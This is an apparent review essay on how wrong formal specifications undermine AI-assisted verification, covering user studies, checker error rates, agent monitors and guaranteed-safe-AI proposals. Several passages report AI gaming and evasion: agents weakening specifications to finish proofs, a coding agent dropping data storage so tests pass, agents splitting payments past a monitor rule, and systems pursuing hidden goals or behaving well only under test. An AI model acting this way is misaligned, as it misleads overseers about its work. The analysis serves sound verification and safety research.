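Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested TiCoder on 15 people. Lahiri describes them as professional developers, but nine were academics. Each participant did three tasks, one with each version of the assistant. Each task was to find the only correct program among five suggestions. One version just listed the suggestions. Another first asked participants to approve or reject two tests, then removed every program that conflicted with their answers. The third hid each test's expected output and asked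 participants to supply it.

Participants gave the right answer in 40% of tasks with the plain list, 84% when they approved tests and 64% when they supplied outputs. Only the improvement to 84% was statistically significant. Removing programs left participants with fewer to choose from, but those who answered the tests correctly still had three or four, so lucky guesses can't explain most of the gain.

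The wording of a question affected the answers. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everybody who saw the proposed answer 0 for [1, 2, 4, 6] approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. If the tool had proposed 3, some people might have approved that too. One such mistake removes every correct program from the list of candidate programs.

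*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to temporal logic. Its tool, ARTEMIS, has a model translate parts of a requirement into FRETISH or another restricted English, usually in several ways. It then shows the user short traces that some translations allow and others forbid. In the Lockheed Martin rule about the automatic pull-up, for example, the model offered both "upon" and "whenever" for the sensor limits. Suppose the response must be immediate, and the pull-up starts at once but ends while the aircraft still exceeds the limits. That trace satisfies the "upon" version but violates the "whenever" version.

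Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 requirements for systems that included a medical ventilator, robots for nuclear work and an autopilot. No requirement needed more than 11 traces, compared with up to 93 for an earlier tool. But a program answered the questions about the traces, always according to a formula that experts had judged plausible. For 14% of the requirements, the model produced no plausible formula in up to 1,000 attempts, and the researchers added the experts' formulas to the candidates before testing the questions. In those cases, a real user would have had only wrong formulas to choose from.

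A real user would also make mistakes. If a user judges each trace correctly 95% of the time, and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all 11 right is 0.95¹¹, or about 57%. Since one wrong answer can eliminate the right formula, such a tool should repeat some questions or let users skip any they are unsure about. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* leaves experiments with human users and wrong answers to future work.

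### Whether assistance made people more accurate

Several experiments have tested other kinds of assistance on people. Their results are mixed.

| Study | Assistance | Accuracy | Time | Confidence or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakhoury and colleagues, 15 programmers | Approving tests | Rose from 40% to 84% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Kaufman and Murali, 86 programmers | English explanations of assertions | No significant change | Longer | Higher when explanations were incomplete |
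| Capozucca and colleagues, 16 students | ChatGPT | Fell in both years | No comparison | Most had little trust in ChatGPT |
| *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, 7 students | A tool based on language models | Rose | Shorter | Students found it helpful |

In *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025), Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues had students write specifications in the B-method, which describes a system's states and the operations that change them. The students did one exercise without ChatGPT and could use it on a later one of similar difficulty. Two instructors graded the results. Among six students in 2023, the mean score fell from 77.9% on the first exercise to 59.8% on the later one. Among ten students in 2024, when the free version of ChatGPT had improved, the mean score fell less, from 73.3% to 70.9%.

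The study had no comparison group, so scores may have fallen because the later exercise was harder. The researchers also asked students to reuse as much of ChatGPT's output as they could while putting correctness first. Students who said ChatGPT had contributed little scored higher, but weaker students may have relied on it more. Today's models are far better than those the students used, so the fall in scores is weak evidence about current tools.

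*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports a study in which seven master's students, who had used Dafny for six weeks, each completed three tasks with the tool and three by hand. They succeeded more often and finished faster with the tool. However, the tasks came with test cases that would pass only if the specification was correct, so somebody had already decided what the programs should do and written it down in a form that Dafny could check. An engineer starting from an English safety requirement has no such tests.

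Favourable opinions are weaker evidence. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated how well machine-written specifications captured what programs were meant to do, and they rated the tested tool's specifications highly. Their ratings don't measure how many of the specifications were correct. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy among the programmers tested by Kaufman and Murali. They took less time on average to approve an incorrect assertion (97 seconds) than to catch one (123 seconds).

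Accuracy improved most clearly when people were asked to judge single cases, but they were choosing programs. None of the four experiments in the table involved temporal logic or asked engineers to approve examples for their own safety requirements.

### How many errors a checker leaves behind

How far one can trust the specifications a checker accepts depends on how many were wrong to begin with, how many of those it catches, and how many good ones it rejects. Suppose a model writes 100 specifications, 30 of which are wrong, and a checker rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the good ones. It accepts 69 specifications, of which 6, or about 9%, are wrong.

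| | Written | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Good | 70 | 7 | 63 |
| Total | 100 | 31 | 69 |

Of the 69 accepted specifications, 6 (about 9%) are wrong. The checker has reduced the error rate by more than two-thirds, but it has also rejected seven correct specifications, which someone has to review again.

The result depends heavily on how many specifications were wrong before checking. If 75 of the 100 were wrong, the same checker would accept 15 wrong ones and about 22 good ones, so 40% of the accepted specifications would be wrong. This helps explain the low figures for contrapuntal languages. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.4 mini wrote about one correct specification for every eleven that failed the test. About half of the accepted specifications still failed, even though checking improved the ratio more than the hypothetical checker would.

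Adding a second checker with the same rates helps only if it makes different mistakes. If its errors are independent of the first checker's, it catches 80% of the remaining six wrong specifications, leaving about one among the 58 accepted, or 2%. If it misses the same six, it only rejects some good specifications, so the share of wrong ones among those accepted rises slightly, to about 10%. Two copies of one model, or two models that misread a sentence in the same way, would be closer to the second case.

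The kinds of errors a checker misses also matter. A checker could have a high detection rate but contribute little to safety if it mostly catches specifications that are too strong, since a failed proof would probably expose those anyway.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Suppose the written requirement is "when a person is detected, the machine stops". The writer also wants the machine to stay stopped until an operator presses reset, but leaves this out because it seems obvious. A model writes G(person → stop). Translated back into English, the formula matches the requirement. Translating the requirement into two different formal languages may well produce equivalent formulas, and a vote among several translations may be unanimous. But the formula still allows the machine to restart as soon as the detector no longer detects the person.

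Any method that compares a specification only with the written requirement can miss errors that appear in both. The collection that supplied claimcheck's Dafny pairs also includes a class in which somebody weakened the requirement and the contract together. Amster and colleagues left this class out of their benchmark because the requirement and the contract often still agree, even though both are wrong about the program's purpose.

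Showing the author the trace {person, stop}, { }, …, where the machine restarts, can reveal the missing condition, because anyone who wants a reset would reject that trace. But TiCoder and ARTEMIS choose cases on which their candidates disagree. If every candidate allows the restart, neither tool would choose this trace. The question about the empty word came up only because the model had filled the gap in two different ways.

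A tool could add candidates with extra conditions, such as one that forbids restarting without a reset, and ask about those too. Somebody would first have to think of the condition, which is the purpose of a hazard analysis such as STPA. If the analysts list an unexpected restart as a hazard, they can show the author a trace of one even if no candidate formula forbids it.

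## What a specification error does in a verified-AI pipeline

In a verified-AI pipeline, people accept an AI system, or code an AI system has written, only if a proof or an automatic check shows that it meets a formal specification. If the specification is wrong, the pipeline can accept a dangerous system and attach a valid proof to it. The three main kinds of pipeline differ in the point at which people state what they want.

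| Pipeline | What the check covers | Where people state what they want |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes or repairs a program and proves it correct | Every run of the program, within a model of the computer | In the requirement or tests behind the specification, and in any review of it |
| Engineers train a neural network or controller and prove a property of it | Every input in a chosen range, sometimes with a model of the surroundings | In the choice of property, range and model |
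| A monitor compares an AI agent's actions with formal rules | Each action the agent attempts | In the rules, and in the list of actions they can refer to |

### The proofs for 123 libraries

According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzz testing, in which a small test program feeds a library generated inputs and reports any crash. The property, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), is that the compiled test program exits normally for every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

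OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes a project that automatically converted existing fuzz tests into 239 formal specifications, so human intent entered mainly through those tests. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof, far too many for anyone to read, and the kernel of the proof language Rocq checked them.

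The specifications were strict enough to expose errors that vacuous ones would have missed. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had not caught, including a buffer overflow in the libexpat library.

But a program can satisfy the no-crash property without doing its job. Suppose a test calls a decompression function and ignores the result. A function that returns nothing for every input would pass, because it never crashes. If the test also asserts that compressing and then decompressing a file gives back the original, that function would fail. So how much each proof shows about correct behaviour depends on which assertions the test's author included. Similarly, a patch that made a library reject every input would stop the crashes. There is no sign that Claude wrote such patches, but the no-crash property alone would not rule them out.

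The proofs also assume a single-threaded program with no dynamic linking, a fixed memory budget, and models of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. They don't cover errors in concurrent code or faulty hardware. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, approves of proving properties of the compiled program because nobody then has to trust the compiler. But he says the models of the processor and of Linux still need validation, and that people should say "verified X properties of Y" rather than call software "verified". Anthropic is publishing some of the proofs, the specifications it could not prove and the components that the proofs rely on, and has invited outsiders to check them.

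Working on the compiled program also avoids the mismatch that can arise when a language model describes a program in another language and then proves things about the description. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from the benchmark SysMoBench, whose developers asked Claude to model Etcd, a distributed database that uses the Raft algorithm. Claude returned essentially the model from the original Raft paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

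In another part of the Anthropic project, the specification had to describe intended behaviour in full. Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it follows a formal specification of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. That specification could itself be wrong, so comparing the new interpreter directly with CPython was a useful extra test. The two agreed on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, and OpenNET describes the roughly 850 disagreements as known edge cases.

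Theorem had earlier used existing software as the specification in *lf-lean*, where a tool takes Rocq code and generates a theorem that any valid Lean translation must satisfy. The requirement is to preserve what the original does, which leaves little room to misstate it. But a faithful translation also preserves the original's mistakes.

### A property for a neural network

Suppose a neural network has to decide whether a camera picture shows a person. The requirement "if there is a person in the picture, the network reports one" has no direct translation into logic, because nobody has a formula for the pictures that contain a person. Engineers can instead check a narrower property called local robustness. For a particular picture x of a person, with pixel values from 0 to 1, it could be

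for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 0.02 at every pixel i: network(x′) = "person"

This property covers every tiny change to the picture but not ordinary changes in lighting. Dimming the picture by 10% changes every pixel brighter than 0.2 by more than 0.02. The network may therefore miss the person at dusk and still satisfy the property.

A learned controller for a vehicle also needs a model of how the vehicle moves. If the model assumes that braking slows a car by 6 metres per second every second, a car travelling at 10 metres per second stops within 8.3 metres. On a wet road with half that deceleration, it needs 16.7 metres. Engineers could specify the right property, that the car always stops for an obstacle 10 metres away, and prove that the controller satisfies it, but the car could still hit one in the rain because the model is wrong.

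No known publication documents a misstated property in the verification of a neural network or a driverless vehicle. This is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because projects seldom publish them.

A proof may also not apply to the network that actually runs. Computers store a network's numbers with limited precision. For example, (1 + 10⁻¹⁷) − 1 is 10⁻¹⁷ in mathematics but 0 in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a developer of the testing library Hypothesis, warns that a proof that treats the stored numbers as real numbers is therefore irrelevant to the running network. The speaker also considers even small language models, with a few billion parameters, far too large for verification tools.

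### Rules for an agent's actions

A monitor for an AI agent checks each action before the agent's tools carry it out. Suppose a company's agent may not pay more than $500 without approval:

G((pay ∧ ¬approved) → amount ≤ 500)

The agent can settle a $5,000 bill in ten payments of $500, and the rule allows each one. If the company wanted a person to approve every large bill, the rule is too weak. A better rule would limit the total paid to each recipient, which requires the monitor to keep a record of earlier payments.

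*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls such monitoring the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production, but notes that the guarantees cover only one or a few steps. In one of the surveyed studies, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. Like the studies of language models, the survey concludes that rules translated from English mostly have the right syntax but much less often the right meaning.

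*Containment Verification* (2026) describes a rule that had no effect even though the proof succeeded. Its method hides implementation details from whatever writes the specification, so that the specification can't simply restate what the program does. In one experiment, the verifier accepted the specification and all three of the method's additional checks passed, but nothing monitored the agent's safety while it ran. The checks had not tested whether each part of the safety condition could ever apply. Something similar would happen if a rule prohibited the action "delete" in a system where agents delete files by running shell commands. The paper proposes confirming, before the final proof, that each safety rule covers at least one reachable case.

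People who know the work, such as the company's accountants, are best placed to notice that a rule doesn't capture what was intended. No known study has tested how often domain experts approve faulty rules that a language model has drafted for an agent. The closest evidence is Kaufman and Murali's study, in which programmers approved about half of the incorrect assertions they saw. Accountants know more about payments than those programmers knew about the functions they were judging, but they probably know less about logic.

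### Why the proof cannot repair the specification

Let R be the set of traces a system can produce, S the set its specification accepts, and I the set its author would accept. The proof shows that R ⊆ S, so the specification accepts everything the system can do. The author wants R ⊆ I. This follows from the proof if S ⊆ I, but I does not appear in the theorem, so the proof cannot establish that S ⊆ I.

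Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is an ideal job for language models because their hallucinations do no harm. The proof checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again. He is right about proofs, but nothing comparable checks the relation between S and I.

A language model can even turn a false claim into a provable one while translating it. Tolmach and Klaus cite an example from FaithformBench, a 2026 benchmark by Cornish and colleagues, which includes the deliberately wrong step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. A model trained to write formal statements translated the step into a Lean theorem in which x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem is vacuously true and Lean accepts a proof of it. All the specially trained models in the benchmark made silent changes of this kind, and the ones best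 at translating correct statements made them most often.

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, warn that an agent rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to weaken the specification instead of finding the bug. The company Axiom uses a Lean tool called comparator to guard against changes to the theorem. Axiom still has people review the specification, since the original theorem can be wrong.

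### How an optimiser finds the gap

Human programmers often write good programs for weak specifications because they know what the program is for. IronFleet's developers removed duplicate requests although their specification did not require it. No such knowledge keeps an optimiser within I. It searches S for the highest-scoring program, and if violating an unstated requirement improves the score, that program lies outside I.

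*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The database still passed its tests. A proof would have given no more protection if its specification covered only the behaviour that the tests checked.

The STL rule about a person near a machine shows how this could happen with a learned controller. The rule allows bursts of movement with pauses between them. No engineer would design a machine to repeatedly pause for 0.01 seconds and then move for 0.49 seconds. But if training rewards output and the machine can stop and start that quickly, this policy is close to the best the rule allows, because it keeps the machine moving 98% of the time.

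Searching through many candidate programs makes a rare flaw likely to turn up. Suppose 1% of the programs that satisfy a specification violate the author's intent, and that these are also the fastest. If a system independently generates 500 programs that satisfy the specification and keeps the fastest, it will keep one that violates the author's intent more than 99% of the time, since the chance that none of the 500 do is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

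All of this can happen even when the system doesn't intend to deceive anyone. *FormalJudge* (2026), which proposes formal checks on agents, raises the further concern that people who understand the checks could design agents that satisfy the specifications while pursuing hidden objectives.

### The odds with twenty requirements

Suppose a pipeline relies on 20 requirements, and each has a 5% chance of being misstated. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one error is about 64%. At an error rate of 10%, the rate at which the five engineers at Scania departed from their answer key, the chance of at least one error would be about 88%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the error rate for each requirement would have to be about one in 390.

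The proof step removes some of the errors. Suppose half of them make a requirement too strong, and failed proofs expose all of these. Each requirement then has a 2.5% chance of being too weak, and the chance that at least one is too weak is still about 40%.

Errors in the same project are unlikely to be independent, because one person may write all the requirements, or one glossary may define their terms. In the extreme case, a single misunderstanding makes either all 20 requirements wrong or none. The chance of at least one error is then only 5%, although the average number of errors is still one. In a milder case, there is a 3% chance that a wrong definition makes every requirement wrong, and separate mistakes bring each requirement's total chance of error to 5%. The chance of at least one error is then about 36%. Dependence could also raise the figure above 64%, up to 100% if no two errors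 ever occurred together, but it is hard to think of a reason why that would happen.

Errors with a shared cause do more harm when rules are meant to back each other up. If two rules each prevent the same accident, the specification allows the accident only when both are wrong. If each rule has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25% when the errors are independent, but 5% when one misunderstanding affects both. Using several specifications therefore adds little protection if they all come from the same author or the same language model.

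The 239 proofs for the 123 libraries have shared causes of this kind. An error in the model of Linux could affect all of them. But one careful review of that model also benefits every proof, which would not be true if the 239 specifications had nothing in common.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a much more ambitious use of verification in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Each system would have a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then either prove that the system meets the specification relative to the world model or put an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

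They argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for powerful systems. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, for example, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

The specification in this proposal is much harder to write than a no-crash property. It should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation, so there is no single author to ask what it means. One example is that a system should never take an action that may plausibly harm a human. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither "harm" nor causation is easy to formalise in general, but they point to existing theories of both, definitions of harm for particular settings, and the use of several specifications at once.

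Critics reply that this moves the problem elsewhere. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that somebody must still show that the world model matches the real world, and would rather spend the time on threat modelling, working out directly what could go wrong and why. The talk's main example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove their products safe for humans. The speaker thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson (2024) argues more generally in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to deduce that an action is safe.

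Supporters of verification can answer that a useful property need not mention harm. A DNA synthesis machine could refuse every sequence that matches a list of known dangerous ones, and an auditor could check both the list and the matching rule. That property is far weaker than "safe for humans", because an unlisted dangerous sequence would pass. Similarly, people can agree on what it means for a software agent to have no access to a file, but somebody has to judge whether denying access prevents the harm. That judgement is a form of threat modelling, so choosing narrow properties doesn't avoid the work that the talk recommends.

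### Positions in 2025 and 2026

The broader programme is still a research goal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes "guaranteed safety by design", and lists verified code, world models with formal guarantees and systems built from verified parts. It says that reliable world models are still hard to build. No known project has guaranteed that a general-purpose AI system will not harm people.

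Verification of narrow properties has advanced much further, mainly because proofs have become much easier to produce. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance on its agenda. Its examples include keeping an agent within approved systems, isolating sensitive processes and limiting how much data can leave. It says verification can secure substantial parts of vulnerable systems, though it won't eliminate all risks. *Containment Verification* also covers only narrow properties, those that refer to an agent's defined actions and the state of the system. These include a rule against contacting an unapproved server, but not one against misleading a customer.

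The sceptics have not rejected these uses. *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't treat it as a substitute for making general AI systems safe. Keles is optimistic about databases and other components with simple, well-defined behaviour. He thinks that the closer software is to its users, the harder it becomes to define a single notion of correctness. He also expects AI to produce too many proofs for the peer review that once exposed trivial specifications to keep up.

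Some developers now plan for people to spend their time on what software should do instead of on its code. In GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype built with Microsoft Research, a team reviews and approves a description of the intended behavior. An agent then writes the program, and the verifier Verus checks the proof. How well this works will depend on how often teams approve a wrong description, and there is no known measurement of that.
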